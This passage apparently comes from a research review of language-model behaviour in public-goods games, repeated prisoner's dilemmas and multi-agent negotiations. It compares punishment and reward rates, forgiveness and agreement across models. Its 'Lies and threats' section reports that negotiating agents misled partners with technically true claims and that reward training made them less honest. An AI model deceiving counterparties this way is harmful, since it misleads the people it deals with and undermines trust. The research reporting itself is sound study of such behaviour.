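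A ratio also depends on how much a model rewards, so a model can have a low ratio while punishing as much as anyone. One can estimate the actual amounts from the earnings. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys four in all. Without punishment, an agent would earn 40 tokens per round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. If *c* is the average contribution and *π* the average earnings, then

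$$\text{punishment tokens per agent per round} = \frac{40 + 0.6c - \pi}{4}$$

Only members of the institution with sanctions can punish, so dividing by the share of agents who joined it gives the amount per member. The ratio then gives the amount spent on rewards, assuming that it compares total tokens:

| Model | Punishments per reward | Share who joined | Punishment tokens per member (estimate) | Reward tokens per member (estimate) |
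|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 99.6% | 1.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 58.9% | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| o1-mini | 0.60 | 28.0% | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.22 | 42.9% | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.71 | 100% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.88 | 70.5% | 3.8 | 4.3 |

These figures are rough. For o3-mini at medium effort, for instance, the paper's figure for total earnings implies 0.9 punishment tokens instead of 1.3.

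o1-mini's ratio is ten times Llama's, but its members spent only about three times as much on punishment. Averaged over all agents, including those who stayed out of the institution, o1-mini spent slightly less than Llama (0.9 tokens compared with 1.1). The ratio is so much higher mainly because Llama spent nearly all its tokens on rewards.

The only comparison here within one model is between o3-mini's three levels of reasoning effort. From low to medium effort, the ratio of punishment to reward more than tripled, mainly because members cut their rewards by more than half. Punishment per member hardly changed. In the single run at high effort, however, punishment seems to have risen sharply.

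Neither a ratio nor a rate adjusts for how much free-riding there was to punish. Free-riding was common in o1-mini's groups and absent from Llama's, so even a model that punished every free-rider would have punished none in a group like Llama's. Li and Shirado avoid this problem by describing the same offence to every model, and they don't offer rewards as an alternative. A reasoning model could therefore punish a given offence less often while groups of reasoning models punish more, because their members commit more offences.

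Rewards can discourage free-riding as punishments do, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether models that rely on rewards understand deterrence at all. In a group of seven, a member who contributes all 20 tokens loses about 15.4 after receiving its share of the pool. If members reward only contributors and spend as much as Llama's members seem to have spent, the rewards more than cover that loss. Unlike punishments, rewards also don't make the group poorer.

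### After one defection

A player can also punish a defection by refusing to cooperate again. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defects in round one and cooperates in the remaining nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others. When the researchers changed the labels and the currency, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two versions of the prompt, both of which used coins.

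| What GPT-4 does from round 2 | GPT-4's points | The program's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects (as it did) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cooperates | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4 earned 18 points more by holding the grudge than it would have by forgiving, and the program earned 72 fewer. GPT-4 gained only because the program never retaliated. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated throughout and earned 80 points each. If one copy had defected in round one, and each had otherwise cooperated only until the other defected, both would have finished with 50.

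Because the game had a known end, equilibrium reasoning would also lead to constant defection, but there is little evidence that GPT-4 used it. GPT-4 answered with a single token, and in further tests it didn't change its play in the last round or when the probability of another round changed. Its unforgiving play is a default, so a model can be conciliatory until something goes wrong and then harsh, without any written deliberation in either phase.

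Akata and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had misread the program by telling it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most against a partner who will cooperate regardless. They next tested whether it would ever forgive by telling it that other players sometimes make mistakes, an idea they took from an experiment with people by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. This time GPT-4 started cooperating again after the defection, although the paper's main text doesn't give a rate.

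The sentence about mistakes changes what a defection says about the partner's intentions. Suppose a partner is either a reciprocator, who means to cooperate as long as the other player does, or an exploiter, who always defects. Let *q* be the probability of a reciprocator before play begins. If nobody makes mistakes, a defection in the first round proves that the partner is an exploiter. If a reciprocator defects by accident with probability ε, the probability that a partner who has just defected is a reciprocator is

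$$p = \frac{q\varepsilon}{q\varepsilon + (1-q)}$$

With *q* at 80% and ε at 10%, *p* is 29%. That may sound too low to justify forgiveness, but the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Cooperating once more with an exploiter costs 5 points. With a reciprocator and *n* rounds left, cooperating earns 8*n*, while defecting earns 10 points once and 5 in each later round, so forgiving gains 3*n* − 5. Forgiving is the better choice when

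$$p > \frac{5}{3n}$$

With nine rounds left, the threshold is 19%, so a player who allows for mistakes should try cooperating again, and one who thinks mistakes are impossible should not. If the partner cooperates once after the defection, the probability that it is a reciprocator returns to 80%, assuming exploiters also make mistakes 10% of the time.

A better opinion of the partner can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also defected against a partner it had been told would cooperate. A player has a selfish reason to forgive only if it expects the partner to respond to its moves. The sentence may suggest such a partner, or it may merely hint that the researchers want leniency. A useful control would be to tell GPT-4 that it might make mistakes itself, which would mention mistakes without excusing the partner.

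These tests didn't vary how much the models deliberated, so we can only infer how deliberation affects forgiveness. A model that considers whether a defection was accidental may find a reason to forgive that it would miss if it answered immediately. But reasoning can also lead a model to keep retaliating, as it did for some models when they could see 80 rounds of past moves.

### When negotiators reason

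Unlike a game defined by a payoff table, a negotiation lets players make offers, respond to them and argue. A conciliatory default may produce more deals, but a high agreement rate isn't always a good sign. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) compared four reasoning models with two non-reasoning ones in five-party negotiations. The non-reasoning models often accepted deals below their own minimum, which inflated their agreement rates. Two of the reasoning models still reached agreement more than 94% of the time.

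Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a similar weakness in less capable models. Nine models bargained over a supply contract in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller, and delay shrank the gains. In the weakest tier, 19.2% of negotiations ended with a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the strongest. The strongest models took longer to agree than the weakest (3.25 rounds versus 2.75) but captured more of the possible gains (98.9% versus 91.0%, before counting the cost of delay).

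Both of these comparisons are between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and a small Gemini 3.1 model with their built-in reasoning off and on, and found no effect on agreement. Five agents negotiated a regulation, such as limits on bank trading or emergency cuts to electricity use. They had 15 turns, after which an authority would decide anything unresolved. On each turn one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counteroffer or leave. None of the 135 runs with reasoning or the 135 without it ended in agreement.

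Agreement was already at zero without reasoning, so the test could only have detected an improvement. Reasoning did affect how the agents negotiated, depending on the model. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 93% of the electricity runs, but at least one agent was still rejecting a core demand at the end of each one. GPT-5.2 at high effort made a counteroffer on every turn of every run.

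Agreement became common (141 of 180 runs) when the agents kept short private notes on what each side had conceded and which issues remained open. Private thinking without that structure didn't help in the one model Andric tested, and neither did reading a ready-made summary of the same kind of information. This fits the view that the content of reasoning matters more than the amount. When Andric combined the notes with DeepSeek's reasoning in one scenario, 12 of 15 runs reached agreement, compared with 14 of 15 with the notes alone. Reasoning therefore did little harm even where agreement was achievable, though about a fifth of the turns in the combined runs were not genuine choices by the model.

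Holding out may have been sensible, since the agents lost no points when the authority took over. Andric replies that simple programs that concede as the deadline approaches reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules. This shows that agreement was possible, but without payoffs we can't tell whether it was better for the agents. Programs that conceded only after another party did never reached agreement, although they softened their positions in 67% of runs.

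In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiators information about their partner's preferences over several issues, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, yet they often offered what the partner valued without securing something they valued themselves. When they had to state a concession and the specific thing they wanted in return before each offer, single turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. GPT-4 similarly failed to make use of what it knew about its alternating partner in the Battle of the Sexes.

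### Lies and threats

A negotiator that calculates might also find more reasons to deceive. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents haggle over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In some trials one side knew both reservation prices (the worst price each would accept), while the other knew only its own and a range for its partner's. In one example, a seller whose minimum for a bag of rice was $1.29 proposed $1.95 as a "fair price". A language model then rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), with 2 for withholding information without lying:

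| Model | Reasoning model | Informed side's honesty | Informed side's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 1.1 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 1.0 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 1.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 1.2 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 1.2 | 38% |

(The figures average the trials in which only the seller was informed and those in which only the buyer was.)

Both reasoning and non-reasoning models misled their partners when they were the informed negotiator, usually with claims that were technically true. The reasoning models were rated slightly more honest, but that difference means little because the judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five contestants, and both non-reasoning models came from Anthropic. Different companies' models can bargain very differently for reasons unrelated to reasoning. When Liang and Xu paired copies of the same model, buyers got 40%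 of the gains on average with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. All five models in the grocery negotiations reached deals at least 97.5% of the time, so agreement rates can't distinguish them.

Despite its misleading claims, the informed side got only about a third of the gains, where game theory predicts it will take most of them. It apparently conceded too much to the ambitious opening offers of its uninformed partner. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents to maximise their profit from bargaining. The agents became better negotiators but less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the result favored the seller, and the two earned less in total than untrained agents did. These effects come from the reward, not from deliberation. But developers also train reasoning models with rewards, so what a model was rewarded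 for could affect its honesty more than how long it thinks.

These experiments provide more evidence about deals, concessions and honesty than about threats, so the evidence on threats has to come from the punishment games. A threat to walk away works only if the partner believes it, and the lowest offer a model will accept in the ultimatum game measures when it would actually refuse a deal. R1's minimum varied little from trial to trial. A proposer who knew that minimum would have to offer R1 about 25 to 30 points, but could probably offer o1 much less. Reasoning could therefore make a negotiator's threats more or less credible, depending on the model.

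The substitute is poor in some respects. In Li and Shirado's version, the partner doesn't learn the minimum before making its offer, so R1 gains nothing by being demanding. Players can't announce a threat, back down from it or make a counteroffer, so the game can't test whether a reasoning model would bluff.
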